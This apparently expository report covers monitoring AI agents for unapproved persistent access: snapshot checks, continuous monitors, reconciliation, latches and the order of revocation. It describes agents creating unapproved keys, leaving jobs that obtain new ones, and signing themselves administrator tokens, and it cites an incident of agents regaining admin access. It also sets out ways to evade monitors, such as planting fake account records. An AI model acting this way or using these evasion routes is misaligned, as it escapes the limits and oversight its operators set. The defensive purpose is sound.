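The model's written reasoning can give the earliest warning. Just before 14:07, the agent might write that it will create a key to run the export, a motive that no log contains. But neither the presence nor the absence of such a sentence proves whether the key exists. Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model produce the audit records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A monitor can use the reasoning as an extra source of suspicion, but it should take the contents of V from the services that issue credentials.

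### Monitors built for agents

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person. When its developers tested it on benchmarks and in simulations, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions in household tasks. Kekatos and colleagues point out that rule languages of this kind mostly examine the pending call, but many attacks consist of calls that are harmless individually. OpenAI's monitoring for long-running models, from July 2026, examines sequences of actions.

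Kekatos and colleagues tested whether rules about past events do better by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data, sending it outside or moving money. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in text that the agent reads, and 71.8% of the 483 attack chains in another collection, STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

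That is too many false alarms for automatic blocking. They occur largely because none of the recorded AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the condition "approved earlier" is never true and the rules fire at every risky type of action. In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is the agent's job there. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 airline and retail runs, where users gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of cases. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks.

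A more specific rule worked better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account records the agent had looked up. On the banking runs, false alarms fell from 44% with the general payment rule to 24%, while detection fell only from 79.2% to 70%. Kekatos and colleagues then defeated their own rule by planting one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker. With that line in place, 94% of the banking runs the rule had flagged passed. They stopped this attack by accepting a record only if it was the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the service that answers the lookup could still get through. Similarly, a credential monitor should take a key's owner and expiry date from the provider's reply, never from text in the agent's files.

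No run in these collections has real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule with a deadline. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly can check such a rule. MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and reported a violation when the export came after 48 hours. This shows that the rule works as written, but not how often such a monitor would be right in practice.

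The contents of the log may matter more than the rule. Shah and Kathrotia built software that records tool calls and also what passes between an agent's prompt, memory and saved sessions. They tested it on 240 constructed runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. The monitor caught 16.7% of the faults using tool calls alone and 98.3% using the full records, with no false alarms in either case. Many of the faults were in the agent's memory or in restored sessions, which a log of tool calls doesn't cover. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records, so an operator would probably catch less than 98.3% on live work. Recording took little time, with a median of 12 to 82 microseconds per record.

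### When a model has to make the judgement

A fixed rule can check whether K3 is on the authorised list. Checking whether a file contains confidential data, or whether a paragraph of reasoning describes a plan to keep access, often requires the judgement of another model, which can be wrong. Content that misleads the agent may also mislead this second model. Shah and Kathrotia therefore prefer fixed checks wherever possible, and these alone caught 91.7% of the faults in their test. Where a check needs a model, they describe systems in which the model only extracts facts, such as the recipient of a message, and a fixed rule makes the decision.

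AgentSpec can pass a doubtful action to a person or ask the agent's model to re-examine it, though the same model may repeat its mistake. AgentGuard, which Koohestani proposed in 2025, builds a statistical model of how the agent moves from one state to another, updates it as the agent runs, and uses it to calculate the probability of outcomes such as failure. It is an early prototype, and its estimates depend on the agent continuing to behave as it has so far. When an agent creates its first key, AgentGuard would have little earlier behaviour from which to estimate that risk.

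*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (June 2026) describes a system that keeps each judgement as a probability until the final decision. Suppose an agent wants to send text based on two messages, and a classifier gives a 45% chance that the first is confidential and a 25% chance that the second is. A monitor that checked each message separately against a 50% threshold would let the agent send the text. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is about 59% (1 − 0.55 × 0.75) if the two probabilities are independent, and 70% (0.45 + 0.25) if the messages are never both confidential. The system uses the highest value that the available information permits, so with a limit of 50% it would block the agent from sending the text.

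This caution matters because errors are often related. A redaction tool that misses a password once will probably miss it again. If the tool misses a password in 10% of files, the system keeps its risk estimate at 10% after a second run, and lowers it to 1% only if the operator has evidence that the errors are independent.

The evaluation used recorded or slightly extended benchmark runs, with randomly generated probabilities in place of a real classifier's output. On 197 runs of shell commands, with the risk limit set at 20%, the system blocked every run that an exact calculation put above the limit and no others. Applying a separate threshold to each judgement caught 71.6% of the runs above the limit. Because success was measured against the exact calculation, these results show that the method approximates it well, but not how many real leaks it would stop. The system's calculation took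 about 0.2 seconds on average for these runs, short enough to do before a call.

Long runs are the main difficulty. When an agent merges many files and the relation between their risks is unknown, the highest possible combined risk can rise towards 100% even if each file is probably harmless. The monitor would then block almost everything or keep asking a person. For credentials, an operator can avoid much of this by leaving the state itself out of the probability calculation, because the provider's records show whether K3 is valid. The model's judgement is then needed only for questions such as whether the task gave the agent a good reason to create K3.

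## What each method misses, and how to combine them

An hourly snapshot check misses an access key that an agent creates at 15:05 and deletes at 15:40. A continuous monitor that started this morning misses an administrator account that an agent created last year. Both gaps occur because a safe history and a dangerous one can produce identical observations. The monitor then has to return the same verdict for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

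### The limit on every monitor

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, prove this in a few lines. Their paper is about teams of AI agents, but the proof applies to any monitor. Let X be a possible history of the system and o(X) everything the monitor observes of it. Let P(X) be 1 if the agent obtained access that nobody approved, and 0 if it did not. Suppose that for two histories, X⁺ and X⁻,

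o(X⁺) = o(X⁻), P(X⁺) = 1 and P(X⁻) = 0.

The monitor's verdict depends only on what it observes, so it raises an alarm in both histories or in neither. If it raises an alarm in both, the one in X⁻ is false, and if it raises none, it misses the unapproved access in X⁺. So no monitor with these observations can catch every case without ever raising a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to monitors that decide partly at random. If such a monitor raises an alarm with probability a after this observation, it misses the danger in X⁺ with probability 1 − a and raises a false alarm in X⁻ with probability a, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. A more capable model reading the same records would face the same limit, because the records do not distinguish the two histories.

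The operator can collect more observations, or let the monitor return "unknown" when an observation fits both a safe and a dangerous history. Drawing on the proof, the operator can also look for blind spots by trying to describe, for each clean result, a dangerous history that would have produced exactly that result.

### What a snapshot check misses

For a snapshot check, the easiest such history is one in which the dangerous state begins and ends between two checks. Engineers had this problem before AI agents existed, in remote attestation, where a trusted computer asks a small device for evidence that nobody has tampered with its memory. Some schemes have the device measure its own memory at intervals. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out that malware can arrive after one measurement and remove itself before the next, so both measurements are clean. (TOCTOU stands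 for "time of check to time of use.")

To be certain of detecting such malware, the device would have to measure itself at intervals shorter than the time the fastest malware needs to arrive and leave, which is impractical according to the paper. Measuring at random intervals also leaves gaps.

*Efficient Kernel Integrity Monitor Design for Commodity Mobile Application Processors* (Heo, Jang and colleagues, 2015) tests the alternative to snapshots, using a hardware module in front of the memory that checks the address of every write. The test attack was a rootkit, a type of malware that hides in the core of an operating system. On a timer, it repeatedly changed the table that programs use to request services such as reading a file, then restored the original entries. A snapshot taken after a restoration would show a normal table. In a simulation of a phone processor, the module detected the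 attacks and barely slowed the system.

That monitor had an easy rule. Nothing should write to the table after the system has started, so a single write is enough for an alarm. Operators of agents have a harder job because creating a key is often legitimate.

A snapshot also omits how a state came about. Suppose that in one case a manager approves a key at 14:00 and the agent creates it at 14:07, while in another the agent creates the key at 14:07 and the manager approves it only at 14:40. At 15:00 the check finds the same key and the same entry on the authorised list in both cases, so it passes both, even though the agent in the second case held unapproved access for 33 minutes.

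An agent can also keep access after its approval ends. *Always-On Agents* describes tokens that remain valid after the consent for them lapses, and permissions granted for one operation that the agent reuses for another. A token looks the same before and after consent lapses, so a snapshot check detects the problem only if someone has updated the authorised list.

### What a continuous monitor misses

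A continuous monitor works out the current state from a starting state and the events since then, so an error in either can last indefinitely. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* starts from a base configuration, s₀, and applies the effect of each tool call in turn. If s₀ omits an administrator account from last year, every later state the monitor calculates will omit it too, unless an event involving that account corrects the error.

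Lost events cause the same kind of error. If the log loses the entry for a key's deletion, the monitor continues to list a key that no longer works, and someone who investigates the alarm will discover the mistake. Losing the entry for a key's creation is more dangerous, and people are less likely to notice it because there is no alarm to investigate.

The third gap is changes made through channels the monitor does not cover. A monitor that intercepts tool calls records nothing when an administrator changes a permission on the provider's website, or when a job the agent left on a server requests a new key.

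Better storage doesn't close these gaps, because it protects only the entries that reach it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an append-only event store, where software can add entries but nobody can alter an old one without leaving evidence. The paper claims that this design gives the monitor "a complete, trustworthy record of agent behavior". But if a script creates a key and no program reports it, the record won't include that event, even if nobody has altered the store.

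A later snapshot can find a state in any of these cases, provided that it persists and the check reads the right service.

The table below compares an hourly check of all the services and machines the company knows about with a continuous monitor that started at 09:00 today. The monitor receives a record of approvals and the cloud provider's audit log, which arrives about five minutes late.

| State | Hourly snapshot check | Continuous monitor |
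|---|---|---|
| An unapproved key, created at 14:07 and still valid | Detects it at 15:00 | Detects it at about 14:12 |
| An unapproved key, created at 14:07 and deleted at 14:25 | Misses it | Detects it at about 14:12 |
| A key that a manager approved 33 minutes after the agent created it | Misses the unapproved period | Detects it |
| An administrator account that an agent created last year | Detects it at the first check | Misses it |
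| An unapproved key that is still valid but whose creation entry the log lost | Detects it at the next check | Misses it |
| An unapproved scheduled job on a server that sends the monitor no events | Detects it at the next check | Misses it |
| An account at an outside service that the company doesn't know about | Misses it | Misses it |
| A password that the agent has learned but not used | Misses it | Misses it |

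Each method detects some states that the other misses, and together they detect six of the eight. These examples illustrate how the methods differ, so the count doesn't indicate how common each state is.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much worse a monitor can perform when it has only part of the record. They ran teams of three agents on structured tasks with several kinds of failure, including agents claiming work without evidence and tasks going to an agent that was less suitable than another. They scored each monitor from 0 to 1, counting both misses and false alarms. In the controlled runs, which used no language model, a monitor that received only the agents' interactions scored 0.81 on unsupported work and 0 on poor assignments. A monitor that received only the tasks and who was doing them scored 0 on unsupported work and 1 on poor assignments. A monitor that had both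 records and the links between them scored 1 on each.

The perfect score is partly due to the design, because the researchers defined the failures using fields in the full record. The zeros are more informative because they show that each partial record lacked the information needed to recognise one kind of failure, as expected from the proof.

The last row of the table is the hardest to improve. Zhang and colleagues exclude an agent's hidden reasoning from what an auditor can use, unless its effect appears in an observable action or output. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a much broader record that covers the agent's prompts, tools, long-term memory and learned skills, as well as the health of the monitoring systems, but not the agent's complete internal state. If the agent learned the password by a route that nobody logged, the recorded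 history looks the same as if the agent had never learned it, at least until the agent logs in.

### Counters and logs as lasting evidence

A snapshot check can detect a transient state if something records it permanently. However briefly a condition p holds, the statement "p has been true at least once" stays true from then on, so it is a stable property even when p is not. To use this, the operator needs a record that changes whenever p occurs, that the agent cannot erase or reset, and that the check can read.

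The simplest such record is a counter that a service increases by one each time it issues an account. Suppose the 15:00 check finds 12 accounts and the counter is at 31. At 16:00 there are 13 accounts. The new one belongs to a new employee and is on the authorised list, so neither inventory shows a problem. But the counter is now at 33. The service has issued two accounts since 15:00 and only one of them still exists, so someone must have created and deleted the other between the checks.

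More generally, let the counter rise from C₁ to C₂, and let N be the number of accounts in the second inventory that were not in the first. The number of accounts that came and went is

C₂ − C₁ − N,

which here is 33 − 31 − 1 = 1. The hourly check still can't identify the account, what it could do or who created it, but the operator now has a reason to search the logs for that hour.

A counter detects only the kind of change it counts. A counter of accounts created, for example, misses an existing account that gains administrator rights at 15:10 and loses them at 15:40. A version number that rises with every change to an account would show that the account had changed. If the service offers no counter, the operator can count the creation entries in the service's audit log, provided the log is complete.

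A monitor can also detect missing events by counting. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019) covers attacks that physically disturb a device to make its program malfunction, for example by skipping an event. The program emits each event twice, so a monitor that counts the events it receives can report when one is missing. Consecutive entry numbers serve the same purpose in an agent's log. If entries 501, 502 and 504 arrive, the monitor can report that it has not received 503.

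Entry numbers do not reveal missing entries at the end of the log. A log that stops at entry 504 looks complete even if the service has already written entry 506. The monitor therefore has to get the latest entry number from the service through a separate request.

The answer also has to be current. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a paper on verifying changes in the state of long-running agents, warns that a signature on a past snapshot does not show that the snapshot is still current. Here, the signature shows only that the service produced the list, so an agent that controlled the connection could answer today's check with a clean list from last week. To prevent this, the checking program can include a new random number in each request and require the service to sign it together with the list.

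A dishonest or compromised server might also give different histories to different readers. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* cites SUNDR, a system for storing files on untrusted servers. SUNDR cannot stop a server from showing users conflicting histories, but users can detect the conflict once they see each other's later operations. An operator can check for such conflicts by regularly comparing the latest log entry the monitor has received with the latest entry available to the snapshot program.

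### Reconciling the log with the snapshots

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a complete, ordered record of updates and their effects is enough to reconstruct every state the system passed through. It follows that if the log does not lead from one correct snapshot to the next, the log is incomplete. This is the basis of reconciliation, which has four steps:

1. Take the last snapshot.
2. Apply every logged event since then, in order, to predict the current state.
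3. Take the next snapshot.
4. Compare the snapshot with the prediction and investigate every difference.

Suppose the authorised list contains keys K11 to K14, and the records for one hour are as follows.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Snapshot at 15:00 | K11, K12, K13 |
| Log | K14 created at 15:12; K13 deleted at 15:30; K15 created at 15:41; K15 deleted at 15:46 |
| Prediction for 16:00 | K11, K12, K14 |
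| Snapshot at 16:00 | K11, K14, K16 |

An operator who checked only the log would learn about K15, which was never authorised and no longer works, while one who checked only the 16:00 snapshot would learn about K16. Comparing the two also shows that K16 has no creation entry and that K12 disappeared without a deletion entry, so the log is missing at least two events from this hour.

The provider's issue counter can help settle that question. Suppose it rose by four during the hour. The log accounts for K14 and K15, and the 16:00 snapshot adds K16, so someone must have created and deleted a fourth key without either action being logged. Reconciliation alone would miss this key, because an unlogged creation followed by an unlogged deletion changes neither the prediction nor the next snapshot.

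Some differences have harmless causes, such as a late log entry or an unlogged expiry, so the operator should check any item that differs again once the log has caught up. If a difference remains, the operator needs to deal with the key and find the cause of the difference. A missing creation entry could mean that the log collector failed, the key came through a channel nobody monitors, or someone switched off the logging.

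After the investigation, the monitor can take the latest snapshot as its new starting state, so an error in its set of valid keys lasts only until the next reconciliation. For example, last year's administrator account enters the monitor's records the first time the operator resets the starting state this way, and the monitor can follow it from then on.

Starting the event feed before taking the first snapshot avoids a gap between the two. If the snapshot is taken at 09:00 and the feed starts at 09:05, neither will contain a key that an agent creates at 09:02. If the feed starts at 08:55, the two overlap. The monitor may then add a key that the snapshot already contains, but adding the same key to a set twice does no harm.

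AWS Config already combines events and readings in another way, by using a change to trigger a reading and recording what it reads from the resources. In AWS's example, someone removes a rule from a security group, which controls the network traffic that may reach a set of virtual machines. AWS Config then requests and records the current settings of the group and of each machine in it. It also checks resources periodically to find changes that did not come through AWS's programming interface. If a resource disappears before AWS Config reads it, though, the event may be the only evidence of what it was.

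### The claim that agents have made snapshots obsolete

Some security vendors argue that agents need continuous monitoring. In *AI Agent Monitoring*, Wise calls point-in-time scans "structurally insufficient" for agents and asks for "continuous observability, not snapshots". Wise wrote the article for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. The article recommends its own list of features as a checklist for buyers and ends by offering a demonstration of Zenity's product. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

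Wise's main point is that an agent can pass a scan before release and later receive more permissions or start using tools that the reviewers never considered. This is a good argument against scanning only once, but a much weaker one against scanning every hour, because repeated snapshot checks detect permissions that an agent gains and keeps. Wise also says that without continuous monitoring, accumulated credentials and permissions stay invisible until someone exploits them, but an hourly comparison with a correct authorised list would expose them.

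The argument is stronger when the danger lies in the agent's actions. Wise's examples include an agent that has always read customer records and starts to query a financial database, and an agent that sends out data in small, regular amounts. Neither necessarily leaves a trace that a snapshot could detect. A monitor in the path of an action can also block it, whereas a snapshot check can only report what remains afterwards.

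These examples are hypothetical, and the article includes no measurements. Heo and colleagues provide better evidence that snapshots miss short-lived changes, and they note that more frequent snapshots slow the system down. But their experiment involved a rootkit that deliberately restored what it had changed. An agent that forgets to delete a key leaves a state that any later check can find.

The claim also doesn't account for the period before a company buys a monitor. Wise writes that agents accumulate tokens, keys and permissions as people update them and connect them to more services. A monitor that starts today receives no events for anything an agent acquired last year. Later in the article, Wise accepts part of this, calling configuration scans a necessary starting point. The article's first requirement is a complete inventory of agents and their permissions, and each reading of that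 inventory is a snapshot.

A company with neither method should therefore begin with snapshot checks, because they can find access that still works, no matter when an agent acquired it. It can then add event feeds, starting with the services where a key that exists for only a few minutes could cause serious harm.

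## Keeping the alarm set until the state is gone

The access key from the bug-fixing task still works after the agent's session ends at 14:30, but many monitors reset their level of suspicion to zero at the end of each session. When the agent begins its next task the following morning, it can use the key without the earlier suspicion counting against it.

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in agents that run in an unattended loop, finding a task, doing it and saving what they learned before finding the next. Every defence they knew of that works within one run reset its risk state when the run ended, while the agent's memory persisted. Small failure rates then add up, so a defence that fails on 5% of tasks has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of failing at least once in 14 tasks. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Wu and colleagues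 point out that the assumption is wrong for a fixed rule, which blocks the same attack on every retry.

An hourly snapshot check is more persistent, because it raises the alarm again every hour until someone deletes the key. But it drops the alarm at the first clean reading. If the agent deletes the key at 15:55 and creates another at 16:05, the 16:00 check will find no key. To keep the alarm on, the operator needs a latch, which is an alarm value that stays set until someone explicitly clears it.

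### Reset, decay and latch

Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, a set of controls that runs outside an agent's existing defences and keeps a risk score from one iteration of the loop to the next. Let rᵢ be the strongest evidence of an attack in iteration i. The score is

Rᵢ = max(rᵢ, gᵢ × Rᵢ₋₁),

where gᵢ is the share of the previous score that carries over. They compared three versions:

- Reset: nothing carries over, so Rᵢ = rᵢ.
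- Decay: gᵢ is always the same number g, which is less than 1.
- Latch: gᵢ equals g until a "structural flag" appears, and 1 from then on.

A structural flag is a violation that a fixed rule can establish, such as tampering with stored memory or resuming a rejected task without new authorisation. A high score alone doesn't set the latch. The importance of an action and a reviewing model's uncertainty don't count towards the score, because otherwise a legitimate deletion of old records could restrict the agent's work for the rest of the session.

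The decaying version has a weakness that follows from the arithmetic. Suppose evidence of strength r appears once and LoopHarness blocks risky tasks while the score is at least t. After k quiet iterations the score is r × gᵏ, so the block ends after

k = ⌊log(r/t) / log(1/g)⌋ + 1

quiet iterations, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With r = 0.8, t = 0.5 and g = 0.7, the ratio of logarithms is 1.32, so k = 2. The score falls to 0.56 after one quiet iteration and to 0.392 after two. If the evidence had been weaker than t/g, or 0.71, the block would have ended after a single quiet iteration, exactly as with reset.

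Slower decay only lengthens the wait. With g = 0.99, k is 47, which is little protection if the agent runs for thousands of iterations, because a leftover access key remains just as usable throughout.

Wu and colleagues tested these values on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of agent tasks with simulated tools. In each run of ten tasks, a warning of strength 0.8 appeared early. After one, two or four quiet iterations, the agent received a task that the warning should have blocked. The task itself was ordinary, so it did not look suspicious. The table shows how often the agent carried out the task in 200 attack runs per setting.

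| Version | After 1 quiet iteration | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decay | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With reset, LoopHarness blocked none of these tasks. In matching runs without the warning, agents completed the task 95.5% to 97.5% of the time regardless of version, so the latch did no harm when nothing triggered it.

A latch also needs something that acts on it. When Wu and colleagues kept the latch but removed the component that restricts the agent, this attack's success rate returned to 97.0%.

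That component also counts suspect irreversible actions, such as payments that no rule permits, and halts the agent when the count reaches a budget B. The count never falls, even if the operator restores the agent's memory to an earlier point. If the agent can take at most m actions per iteration, it can take at most B + m − 1 unauthorised actions of this kind. With B = 3 and m = 2, the limit is 4 however long the agent runs.

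Some actions go against the operator's wishes but break no written rule, so only a model can recognise them. If the model detects each iteration containing such an action with probability at least δ, the expected number of these actions is at most m/δ. Nobody has measured δ. In a test with attackers who knew the whole design, LoopHarness's lowest rate of stopping attempts was about 51%, or 39% when the checking model had the same role as the agent's own, but Wu and colleagues say this is not a direct estimate of δ.

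### The cost of an alarm that nobody can clear

LoopHarness has no way to clear its latch. In a separate availability test, where the attacker's only aim was to set the latch, the full completion rate for legitimate work was 0.0%. Every run had at least one blocked task, though the agent could still have finished others. The simpler defences Wu and colleagues used for comparison had full completion rates of 90.7% to 100% under the same attack. None of the LoopHarness runs ended in a forced halt, the step that calls an operator, so an attacker could have stopped a company's work without anyone being asked for help.

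Wu and colleagues conclude that clearance should be explicit, authenticated and limited to a particular scope, and that the latch should not release just because time has passed. They did not build or test such a procedure.

Their attack results should also be read with caution. In the main test, the full LoopHarness system cut attack success to 0.1%, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the simpler defences. But the researchers aimed each family of attacks at a particular component of LoopHarness, so the test mostly shows that the components work as intended. The difference was much smaller in another test, on tasks held back from tuning, where the attacks left evidence within a session. Attack success there was 6.2% with an ordinary single-session defence and 0% with LoopHarness. All the tools were simulated, and each set of results comes from one random seed and one assignment of models to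 roles. The decay formula doesn't depend on these results and applies to any score that shrinks by a fixed proportion.

An attacker can also avoid the latch by leaving evidence that raises the score without breaking a fixed rule, in which case the score decays as before. This matters less for persistent states, because a fixed rule can establish facts such as "this key is not on the authorised list".

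An operator can limit the disruption from false alarms by giving each item its own latch. The latch for K3, the leftover access key, might stop the bug-fixing agent from getting new credentials while the company's other agents keep working. The operator should store latches where no agent can change them, as with approvals and audit records. Shah and Kathrotia add that restoring an earlier session removes part of its history, so a latch stored in that history could disappear.

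### Removing each kind of state

A latch can be cleared only after the state has been removed, and the usual signs of removal can mislead. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent whose task has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a real transaction. All three signs were accurate, but none of them showed whether the message was still in the queue.

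The table gives the removal for each class of state, with signing keys in a separate row because they need different treatment.

| Class | Removal | What may survive | Check before clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Revoke the key, then delete it | Tokens and accounts that someone created with it; requests already accepted | The service rejects the old key, and nothing made with it remains unapproved |
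| Signing keys | Replace the key and reject everything signed with the old one | The old key, if a service still accepts the previous version | Every service rejects a test token signed with the old key |
| Resources | Stop the job and cap the budget | A schedule that restarts the job; capacity reserved in advance | No unapproved job is running or scheduled, and the cap is in force |
| Footholds | Delete the item, or rebuild the machine | A second item that reinstalls the first | A new inventory after a restart matches the authorised list |
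| Stored data and instructions | Delete or correct every copy | Session history, other agents' memories, the model server's cache | A search of every store finds no copy |
| Authority passed to other agents | Revoke the grant and everything derived from it | Queued tasks and messages in transit | Each service rejects the grant, and someone has accounted for every message |

Rebuilding the machine is the safest choice if the agent had administrator rights on it, because the agent could have changed the programs that list the machine's jobs and services. For intruders in general, the *Eviction Strategies Tool* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes a database of countermeasures matched to what the intruder did.

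After an operator restores an agent to an earlier point, the model server's cache may still hold the results of processing text that the operator meant to discard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which these cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The discarded text was no longer in the request, so searching the agent's prompt wouldn't have found it. Rebuilding the cache fixed the problem in every case.

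With delegated authority, the operator can also remove too much. Suppose a second agent tests exports for the bug-fixing agent and prepares reports for the finance department. Deleting it would stop the reports, but leaving it unchanged might let it continue under the bug-fixing agent's authority. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. Zhu and Wang add that the operator must explicitly move the agent's remaining work to the other authorisation and record the change.

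Suspending an agent's identity before deleting it also helps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes registered, active, suspended and retired identities, so that ending an agent's access doesn't erase the records of what it did.

### Self-renewing access and the order of removal

Deleting an agent's unapproved account doesn't remove its access if the agent holds the key that signs login tokens. Suppose an hourly check finds an unapproved administrator account at 15:00, and an administrator deletes it at 15:05. At 15:06 the agent signs itself a new administrator token and uses it to create another account. If this repeats every hour, the agent has no account for one minute in 60, but it can still sign itself a token during that minute. On 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access using a signing key left over from earlier activity.

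Human intruders have used the same method for years. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* explains that a stolen token-signing certificate lets an attacker log in as any existing user without needing their password or leaving traces. Resetting every password in the company would not stop such an attacker.

Replacing the signing key once may not be enough either. Kerberos, a login system that many company networks use, signs its tickets with the password of a special account, and that account keeps its last two passwords. If an intruder has stolen the current password, the first reset keeps it on record as the previous password, and a second reset removes it. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) warns that after a single reset, another login server on the network may still use the old password. A security consultant quoted in Dark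 Reading's *The Long Road to Rebuilding Trust After Golden SAML-Like Attacks* similarly recommends replacing Microsoft's token-signing certificates twice in rapid succession.

Removal also has to happen in the right order. CISA insists on this in CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, written for agencies that intruders had entered through tampered SolarWinds software. It starts by establishing which systems the intruder could have reached. An operator of agents has an advantage over those agencies, because it can pause its own agent immediately. A reasonable order is:

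1. Pause the agent and every agent it can instruct, and stop services from issuing them anything new.
2. Save the logs, and list everything the agents hold or could have read, including signing keys.
3. Close the route by which the agents could read a signing key, then replace the key, twice if necessary.
4. Make every service reject requests that rely on the old authority.
5. Delete the remaining keys, accounts, jobs and grants, and rebuild machines where necessary.
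6. Trace queued tasks and messages in transit.
7. Run a new check of everything on the list.

If the operator deletes accounts before replacing the signing key, the agent can recreate them. If the operator replaces the key while a leftover program can still read it, the agent gets the new key too.

Steps 1, 4 and 7 follow the protocol of Zhu and Wang, which first retires the old authority in a central record and then sets up a barrier at each service. The barriers can't all take effect at once. Suppose the operator retires the authority at 15:05:00, the cloud provider's barrier takes effect at 15:05:20, and a storage company's at 15:06:10. If the storage company accepts a queued export at 15:05:40, before its barrier takes effect, the operator has to list the export and find out what it did. From 15:06:10, both services reject everything that relies on the old authority.

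The new check should start after the last barrier is in place. A clean result normally applies only to the start of the scan, but the barriers make "no service accepts the old authority" a stable property, so it will still be true when someone reads the result.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a small set of simulated cases without a live provider. In all three runs where the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, an action that the agent had already scheduled still went through. In four runs with barriers, including one with a restart and one with an outdated process, the service rejected the action. This supports the order but is weak evidence about real services, many of which don't offer such barriers.

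CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise* says that full removal would require an agency to disconnect its network from the internet for three to five days. Removing one leftover access key takes only minutes, so it is worth finding out early whether the agent could have read a signing key.

### Who may clear the alarm, and on what evidence

In the bug-fixing example, an administrator deleted K3 at 15:05, and a job that the agent had left running obtained K4 at 15:20. An alarm that cleared itself whenever the list of unapproved keys was empty would have been off for those 15 minutes, although the job was still running. Before clearing the latch, the operator needs to know that K3 is gone, how the agent obtained it, what anyone created with it, and whether anything could obtain another key.

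The evidence should come from a check that starts after the removal and reads the services with the monitor's own credentials. The check should also try the old key, since a provider can remove a key from its list before all its servers reject it. The CISA guidance has a similar final phase, which Cybersecurity Help (2021) summarises as actions to ensure that the removal succeeded.

In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the check can have three results: the old authority is gone, something still depends on it, or the evidence is missing or contradictory. The alarm can be cleared only in the first case. In the other two, it can't be cleared because of a timeout, repeated failed attempts, a majority of clean readings or the agent's own assurance that it has stopped.

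Some services will never provide enough evidence that the state is gone. If an outside company offers no way to list the agent's permissions, block them or confirm that they have expired, the operator cannot tell whether the agent still has them. The operator may accept that risk, since the alternative could be to stop using the service, but it should leave the latch set and record an exception with a named owner and an end date.

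Normally, only the person who could have approved an item may clear its latch. Clearing a latch, like changing the authorised list, requires a login that no agent can use. For signing keys and administrator accounts, it is sensible to require a second person who did not do the removal, because people are poor at spotting what they forgot.

A clearance should name the item, the services it covers and the time of the check, so that a clearance for K3 can't switch off an alarm for K4. It should not erase the history, because an investigator may need to learn that the agent held K3 from 14:07 to 15:05. If the account's owner decides the agent should keep an item, the owner can add it to the authorised list with its permissions and an expiry date. This ends the unapproved state even though the agent still holds the item.

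This approach works only if people respond to the alarms. Wu and colleagues warn that a system that halts and calls for help will stay unavailable if nobody is assigned to answer. The pressure to add an automatic timeout will be greatest when unanswered alarms pile up, but that is also when a timeout would clear the most uninvestigated alarms.

### Credentials that expire

An expiry date ends a state even if nobody finds it, but it also makes snapshot checks more likely to miss the state. The table shows the size of this trade-off, assuming, as before, that an unapproved credential does $10,000 of harm a day and that the operator cannot predict when the agent will obtain it.

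| Lifetime | Harm if nobody notices | Chance that a daily check catches it | Chance that an hourly check catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $35 | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 hour | $417 | 4.2% | 100% |
| 24 hours | $10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| No expiry | No limit | 100% | 100% |

For a single credential, the shorter lifetime is better. But if the agent repeatedly obtains short-lived credentials, the low detection rate becomes a problem, because the operator may never find out. Short lifetimes therefore work best with a log of every credential issued.

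The harm column also assumes that the harm stops at expiry, but five minutes is long enough for an agent to create an administrator account that outlasts the credential. Expiry therefore shouldn't clear a latch automatically, because the operator still has to check what the agent made with the credential. Expiry dates also don't restrict an agent that has the signing key, since it can write any date into a new token.

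*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. Tasks often take longer than that, so agents need to renew their tokens, and the operator can revoke access by refusing the next renewal. The token then stops working within five minutes, or two and a half on average. This suits tokens that a service can check without contacting the issuer, which are otherwise very hard to revoke. Renewals add delay and traffic. An agent that runs 24 hours a day renews its token 288 times, so a company with 1,000 such agents has to handle 288,000 renewals a day, or about three a second.

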